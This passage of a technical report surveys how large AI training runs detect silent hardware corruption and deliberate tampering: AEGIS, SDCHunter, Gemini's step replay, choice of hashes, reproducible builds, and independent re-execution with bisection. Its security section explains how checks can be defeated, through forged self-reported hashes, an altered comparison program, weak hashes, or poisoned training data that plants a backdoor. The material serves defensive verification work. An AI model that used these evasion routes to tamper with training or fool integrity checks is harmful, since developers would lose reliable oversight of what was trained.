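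Meituan's check also repeats calculations on the same chip. Its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 560-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of accelerators. The check recalculates FlashAttention gradients at an adjustable interval and compares the results bit by bit. Meituan chose this operation after finding it the most sensitive to silent corruption, which it attributes to the operation's mix of matrix and vector arithmetic.

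Unlike AEGIS's fingerprints, Meituan's check repeats calculations that training would otherwise do only once. It also needed a deterministic version of the attention gradient routine, which ran at 95% of the speed of the ordinary one. The deployment shows that the method is practical, but not how well it works, because Meituan doesn't report how many corruptions the check found.

The experiment by Xia and colleagues shows that detection depends heavily on which operations are repeated. Across all sizes of injected error, their alarms detected 71% of forward-pass errors in the Llama model and 63% in the Qwen model. All the missed errors were outside the repeated query and key calculations, and errors in the attention weights and the scores used to compute them made up 29% of the total. AEGIS's fingerprints inside FlashAttention cover these values.

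### What AEGIS found in 35 million GPU-hours

ByteDance ran AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours, including jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. AEGIS identified 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, a rate equivalent to one about every eight days on 10,000 GPUs running continuously. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss, so monitoring only for such failures would have missed the other 15.

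Comparing repeated calculations found 12 of the incidents, while the checksums and their warnings found six. ByteDance applied the checksums to only a sample of operations to save time, so the lower count doesn't mean they are less effective. With all checks running, AEGIS slowed training by at most 2.6% in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. Sampling reduced the slowdown to 0.86% in production.

Lei and colleagues also tested AEGIS on eight machines that had already produced silent errors. They trained a model ten times on each machine. AEGIS detected all eight, although no single one of its methods did. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected two. ByteDance had already removed GPUs that failed such tests before training, so this sample mostly contained faults that the tests are bad at finding. An earlier ByteDance study found that the diagnostics detected about 70% of faulty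 GPUs.

Some of the defects were intermittent. On one GPU, only one of 50 identical training runs gave a different loss. The engineers then repeated the matrix multiplication responsible 920,000 times and saw only three distinct wrong results. Another GPU passed every test after a restart, but its fault returned a month later. Passing a test after a restart is therefore not enough reason to put a GPU back into service.

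All the incidents in Lei and colleagues' study came from lasting hardware defects that produced errors only some of the time. This pattern may partly reflect how AEGIS works. It confirms a fault when two calculations on the same GPU disagree, so a GPU that produces the same error every time can pass. SDCHunter compares different GPUs, so it can find such defects, and some of the GPUs it identified failed in every replay. The two systems therefore complement each other, and ByteDance uses both.

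AEGIS issued 21 warnings based on unusually large checksum differences. Eleven came from GPUs with confirmed faults, and six came from one suspicious GPU whose fault offline tests could not reproduce. Three others came from different GPUs while models were warming up, when unusual values are common. These warnings help operators choose which machines to test, but on their own they are too uncertain to justify removing a machine.

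### Google's replay of suspicious steps

Google also repeats work when a run looks abnormal, but it responds to subtler signs than a crash. The first *Gemini* report (2023) describes using deterministic replay to isolate wrong calculations, testing idle machines, and keeping spare machines ready to take over. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster version in which the system immediately repeats any step with suspicious metrics and compares checksums of each chip's intermediate results to locate the source of any corruption.

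During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption. That is about one in 6,700 of all steps. The other 94% of replays were false alarms or did not reproduce a fault. Replaying that many steps adds only about 0.25% to the computation.

The replays let Google find a chip with intermittent errors within a few minutes of its first symptoms. In earlier large runs, finding such a chip could take many hours, and engineers had to discard and repeat many steps that might have been corrupt.

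Like the detector that Altenbernd and colleagues tested, Google's method can miss an error that changes the weights but leaves the metrics looking normal. A team could catch some of these errors by also replaying a few randomly chosen steps. Replaying one extra step in 400 would double Google's replay overhead to about 0.5%, but it would find only faults that occur often.

### Faults that deployments don't count

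These deployments show that silent faults occur in large runs and that teams can find many of them with reasonable overhead. They cannot show what share of faults the checks detect, because nobody knows how many went undetected. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. ByteDance removed faulty GPUs, which probably caused much of this decline, but the count would also fall if the remaining defects were mainly ones that AEGIS cannot detect.

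At ByteDance, SDCHunter identified 40 GPUs and AEGIS 13, while Zhou and colleagues report 21 defective machines from OpGuard. Adding these counts would also be wrong, because the three systems operate together in the company's clusters and may have found some of the same hardware.

Lei and colleagues looked for faults that AEGIS had missed by replaying whole jobs and investigating unexpected crashes. They found one more defective GPU, whose error had occurred outside the Transformer backbone, the stack of attention and feed-forward layers that AEGIS protects. These tests make it less likely that AEGIS missed many frequent faults, but they could easily have missed rare ones.

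AEGIS also does not check standalone element-wise operations, which calculate each output number separately. The AdamW update is a typical example, because each new weight depends only on that weight's own gradient and running averages. AEGIS checks the matrix multiplication that produces a weight gradient, but not the optimizer update that uses it.

Some defects could affect the optimizer step in particular. Zheng and colleagues took four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication and tested them in different number formats. All four gave correct results in BF16 on their Tensor Cores, but three gave wrong results in 32-bit arithmetic on the general-purpose cores, which is what optimizers normally use. Four GPUs are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that correct BF16 matrix multiplication does not mean the optimizer is working correctly.

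A replica check does not fill this gap if the optimizer is sharded, so a team using both methods would still need to repeat a sample of optimizer updates on a second rank.

Gradient averaging has a similar gap. Lei and colleagues observed no corruption from communication, which they attribute to the error checks built into network links and memory. Those checks protect data in transit but not the additions in an all-reduce, and AEGIS does not test those additions either. Their observation is therefore weak evidence that the sums were correct, and a team would still need the separate checksum for reductions.

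## Security analysis: deliberate corruption and independent re-execution

A replica check has the same blind spots whether an error is accidental or deliberate. A shard with a single owner has no second copy to compare, and a wrong averaged gradient still reaches every replica. But conclusions that assume random errors don't apply to deliberate ones. SDCHunter detected 91% of the errors ByteDance injected, but those errors simulated hardware faults, so that rate doesn't predict how well it would detect errors chosen by an attacker. Majority votes, short hashes and small random samples are also less reliable against an attacker.

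### Copies that fail together

Comparing copies works well against random faults because two chips are very unlikely to produce the same wrong bits. If one machine in 1,000 has a hidden defect, the chance that two particular machines both have one is about one in a million, and even then their wrong results would probably differ. This calculation no longer applies if one person has administrator access to both machines, because a single change can affect both in the same way.

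SDCHunter assumes that replicas fail independently. Zheng and colleagues note that it can handle several faulty replicas, as long as they don't all produce the same wrong hash. If they do, voting can't resolve the case, and engineers must rely on known-good machines and the manufacturer's diagnostics. That assumption is reasonable for worn circuits, but not for deliberate corruption by someone with access to the whole cluster.

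SentinelOne's *fast16*, an analysis from April 2026, describes a sabotage tool from about 2005 that targeted high-precision engineering software, not neural networks. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers concluded that the attackers wanted to produce "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". Symantec's *Fast16*, a later analysis, confirmed that the tool was for sabotage and found that it could spread within the target's network but not beyond it. An engineer who repeated a calculation on another infected machine would therefore have got the same wrong answer, so agreement between machines at such a site would have been no evidence that a result was correct.

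The defence is to keep at least one copy out of reach of whoever could alter the others. That copy needs its own administrators, accounts and source of software. Two groups of machines at Argonne that received their Python environment from the same archive would not be separate in this sense. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verde* that even separate companies can suffer related faults if they use the same data centre. Running the copy on a different type of chip also protects against a design flaw in one type, but different chips often round differently, so comparing their hashes requires special software.

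### Who computes and compares the hashes

Megatron's and PCCL's checks both rely on each machine to hash its own weights. This is usually safe with random faults, because a chip that miscalculated an update will normally still hash the wrong weights correctly. But if an attacker controls the machine, it may send a hash that wasn't computed from the weights it uses.

A machine outside the training cluster should therefore compute some of the hashes. Checkpoints are a natural time to do this because the weights leave the cluster anyway. A storage server with its own administrators can hash the files it receives and compare the result with the hash from the training machines. Normally only one replica writes checkpoints, so each of the others would have to write one occasionally. The server should always hash the final weights, since people will use those.

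The INTELLECT-2 project applied this principle to its volunteers but not to its own training machines. While generating answers, a volunteer's computer recorded a fingerprint of the model's last activations every 32 tokens, and a trusted machine then recalculated the activations to check them. Jaghouar and colleagues note that this can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answers, and that the trusted machine can check a random sample. Volunteers don't know which answers it will check, so they have a reason to do all the work properly. The fingerprints tolerate small differences between GPUs, so they suit detecting a substituted model but could miss a single wrong bit. For the training machines' work, volunteers only compared each new checkpoint with a hash from those machines, which would match even if the machines had trained the model incorrectly.

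Some chips can run a program in an isolated area and sign a statement identifying that program. An outsider can then trust a hash from that program without trusting the machine's administrators. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) point out in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that this guarantee disappears if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

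The program that compares the hashes also needs protection. If someone alters it to always return "match", its output will look like that of a healthy run. A second program can repeat the comparison if every hash is also sent to a log on a separate machine, where the training machines can add entries but not change them. The team can also occasionally change a value in a test copy and confirm that the check raises an alarm.

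### Choosing a hash

Almost any good 64-bit hash is adequate for accidental errors, because a random change has about a one in 18 quintillion chance of leaving the hash the same. That probability doesn't apply to deliberate changes, because they aren't random. Keiblinger and colleagues describe PCCL's hash as simple and non-cryptographic. Such hashes are designed for speed, with no guarantee that two inputs with the same hash are hard to construct. The XOR fingerprints in OpGuard and AEGIS also lack this guarantee, which is reasonable for tools that look for hardware faults and software bugs.

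A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 does provide this guarantee, and nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Megatron's check uses SHA-1, an older cryptographic hash for which researchers published two different files with the same hash in 2017. Matching the hash of data that the attacker did not choose is much harder, and nobody has published a practical way to do it for SHA-1. A team worried about tampering should still use SHA-256.

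A fresh random key can make a much faster function safe for comparisons during a run. The checker waits until the weights are final, then picks a random key r and sends it to every machine. Suppose one copy has the weights 3 and 5, and another has 4 and 4. Both pairs add up to 8, so a plain sum would miss the difference. Instead, each machine multiplies its second weight by r, adds the first weight, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. For whole numbers r from 0 to 100, the remainders of 3 + 5r and 4 + 4r are equal only when r is 1, so 100 of the 101 possible keys reveal the difference.

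A real version would multiply successive weights by successive powers of r and use a much larger prime than 101. With five billion weights and a prime near 2⁶¹, the chance of missing a difference is less than one in 400 million, however someone chose the difference. This holds only if nobody knows r before the weights are final. It also covers only the weights that a machine uses to answer, so the checker still needs to hash some of the weights itself.

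SHA-256 is the better choice for permanent records. With a keyed check, whoever creates the record would have to know the key at that time, so the key would no longer be unpredictable to them.

### Checking the software itself

If two sides run the same altered library, their results can match exactly, even if they have separate administrators. Teams usually protect software with digital signatures, but a signature shows who released a file, not that the file came from the source code engineers reviewed. Someone may have tampered with the computer that compiled it.

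Reproducible builds close this gap. Developers set up compilation so that the same source code always produces an identical file. Several people can then compile the code on separate computers and compare hashes before anyone signs the result. If one computer has been compromised, its file will differ from the others.

Outsiders can't rebuild software whose source code isn't public. Arun and colleagues note that this is true of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines. A team can still confirm that every machine has the same version and repeat some calculations with independently written routines.

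A reproducible build also does not show that the source code is correct. The seven-year-old PyTorch bug that OpGuard found would have been in every correctly built copy.

### Committing to a run and repeating parts of it

In independent re-execution, a separate party repeats some or all of the training on its own machines. The trainer first commits to the inputs and results by publishing their hashes, so that nobody can change them later without detection. The procedure has four steps:

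1. Before training starts, the trainer publishes hashes of the data manifest, code, settings, random seed and starting weights.
2. During training, the trainer saves and hashes a full checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. After the trainer has published these hashes, the checker chooses some intervals, obtains the saved state from the start of each one and verifies its hash.
4. The checker reruns those intervals with the committed data and code, then compares the hash of each final state with the trainer's.

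Independent re-execution doesn't require replicas in the trainer's run. Under full sharding, each master weight exists only once in the run, but the checker recomputes it. The checker also hashes the result itself, so it doesn't have to trust a hash from the trainer's machines.

The trainer can combine all the state hashes into a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. That last hash represents the whole record. With 1,024 states, the trainer can prove that a particular state belongs to the record by supplying ten other hashes, which total 320 bytes with SHA-256.

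The checker should choose the intervals at random, and only after the trainer has published the hashes. If only one interval is wrong, rerunning 1% of them has a 1% chance of including it, as with a sample of optimizer updates. Deliberate corruption need not recur as a hardware defect usually does, so complete assurance requires rerunning every interval. Each interval starts from a saved state, so several checkers can work on different intervals at the same time. If every interval passes, the checks cover the whole run, from the starting weights to the final ones.

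Repeating the whole training run at least doubles the computation. Software that gives the same bits on different chips can add more; it added 67% when Arun and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Re-execution still takes far less computation than cryptographic proofs of correct training, which take at least 10,000 times as much as the training itself.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

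If the trainer's and checker's hashes disagree, either could be wrong. An outsider could rerun the whole interval to find out which, but bisection avoids this by repeatedly halving the range where the disagreement could have started.

Suppose an interval contains 1,024 operations. Both parties start from the same state, first differ at operation 700, and end in different states. They begin by comparing hashes of the state at the midpoint, after operation 512. The hashes match, so the disagreement begins later. The table shows all ten comparisons.

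| Comparison | State after operation | Hashes | Remaining operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | match | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | match | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | match | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | match | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | match | 700 |

Ten comparisons are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A referee then runs operation 700 from the state that both parties agree on after operation 699. At least one party's result will be wrong.

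A difference between the parties' states can disappear through rounding and return later. Bisection may then end at a later operation than the first one that differed, but the parties will still have started that operation with the same state and finished it with different ones.

In Srivastava and colleagues' version, an auditor reruns the training and uses bisection to find the first saved state that differs from the trainer's. A judge with enough compute for only a short piece of training then settles the dispute. This also protects an honest trainer, because the auditor has to show exactly where the training went wrong. A trainer who doesn't supply a requested hash in time fails the audit.

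Verde uses fewer rounds than bisection by comparing many hashes in each round. For the 1,024 operations above, each party could first send hashes of the states after operations 32, 64, 96 and so on. The first mismatch would be at 704, so they would then send the 32 hashes for operations 673 to 704 and find operation 700 in the second round.

Verde first narrows a dispute to one training step and then to one operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. For each operation, both parties record what it does and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee settles the dispute according to what differs:

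- **The operation.** The referee checks which one belongs to the agreed model.
- **An input.** The referee traces it to the saved state or earlier operation it came from, where the parties still agreed.
- **Only the output.** The referee runs the operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

This method needs only one honest party among five, whereas a majority vote needs three. If all five are dishonest, the referee will reject four and accept the fifth party's wrong result, so it still matters that the parties are administered separately.

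### Getting the same bits on different hardware

Rerunning training is a reliable check against tampering only if the results must match exactly. An earlier method, proof-of-learning, compared saved weights but allowed small differences because GPUs round differently. According to Srivastava and colleagues, other researchers were then able to forge its records.

Srivastava and colleagues developed a way to get identical results from different GPUs. The trainer calculates each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. Values close to a rounding boundary can still round differently. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor follows the record.

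The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition model with 23 million parameters, from scratch. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. Results matched exactly for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step, but without those corrections the models drifted apart. The researchers also had to write their own dropout routine, because PyTorch's random-number function could give different results for long inputs even with the same seed.

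Because the auditor follows the trainer's rounding record, a dishonest trainer has a little influence over the auditor's result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to insert a chosen backdoor, because the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, avoids such a record by fixing the order of additions. In a matrix multiplication, the GPU can calculate several output numbers at once, but it adds the terms of each one in a set order. In a demonstration with some Llama models, a CPU also produced the same bits as a GPU, so a referee could use a different kind of chip. The researchers measured the library's speed on four types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained models with 66 million and 1 billion parameters, but only fine-tuned one with 8 billion because their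 GPUs had too little memory to train it fully.

Neither method is close to working at the scale of large training runs. Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training to future work, and RepOps guarantees matching results only when each party uses a single GPU. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic, while most large runs use 16-bit numbers for most calculations. To check a run on thousands of GPUs, the second party would have to reproduce the order in which those GPUs added their partial outputs and gradients. Li's attempt to reproduce Pythia with fewer GPUs did not match the original run bit for bit because the order of these additions differed.

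Re-execution on the same type of hardware seems much closer to practical use. ByteDance keeps its deterministic settings on during normal training and records the order of communication so that a replay can follow it. An outside checker could probably use such a record to replay the training on a separately administered cluster with the same type of hardware. That would protect against tampering with the trainer's machines, but not against a flaw in the chips' design.

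### What a rerun can reveal

The table assumes that the checker reruns the affected interval correctly and that healthy machines give identical bits.

| Source of the error | Does the rerun reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong gradient on one replica | yes |
| Wrong sum during gradient averaging | yes, if the checker adds the gradients itself |
| Wrong update by the only owner of a shard or expert | yes |
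| Change to stored weights or optimizer state during the run | yes |
| Training text that differs from the committed data | yes |
| Poisoned text or a wrong corpus in the committed data | no |
| Bug or wrong setting in the committed code | not if the checker runs the same code |
| Altered starting weights | only if the checker can recreate them from the seed |
| Design flaw in the chips that both parties use | only on different hardware |

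Re-execution therefore covers every place where a replica check lacks a second, separately computed value. But it can't show that the inputs were right. If the committed data contains the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment, an honest checker will reproduce the backdoor exactly. Likewise, if EleutherAI had committed to a manifest that listed the full Pile under the wrong name, a rerun of the mislabelled Pythia model would have passed at every interval. In Verde, the client supplies the data and starting weights, and the protocol assumes both are correct.

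Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for more direct evidence of what a model had trained on. In their method, the trainer commits to the random seed in advance, which leaves less freedom to pick a convenient data order later. The verifier then tests whether saved versions of the model predict particular texts unusually well, since models briefly overfit to text they have just seen. In their experiments, this caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on proof-of-learning. But Srivastava and colleagues caution that models may not always overfit in this way, and Arun and colleagues note that the method lacks rigorous guarantees. It can help establish which data a trainer used, but someone still has to judge whether that data was suitable.

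Bugs in the committed code are somewhat easier to detect. Besides a program, the parties can commit to a precise description of the model and the order of its arithmetic. A checker can then write a separate program from that description and still expect identical bits, so a coding error in only one program would cause a mismatch. An error in the description, such as Poolside's choice to sum certain gradients in BF16, would be in both programs and cause no mismatch.
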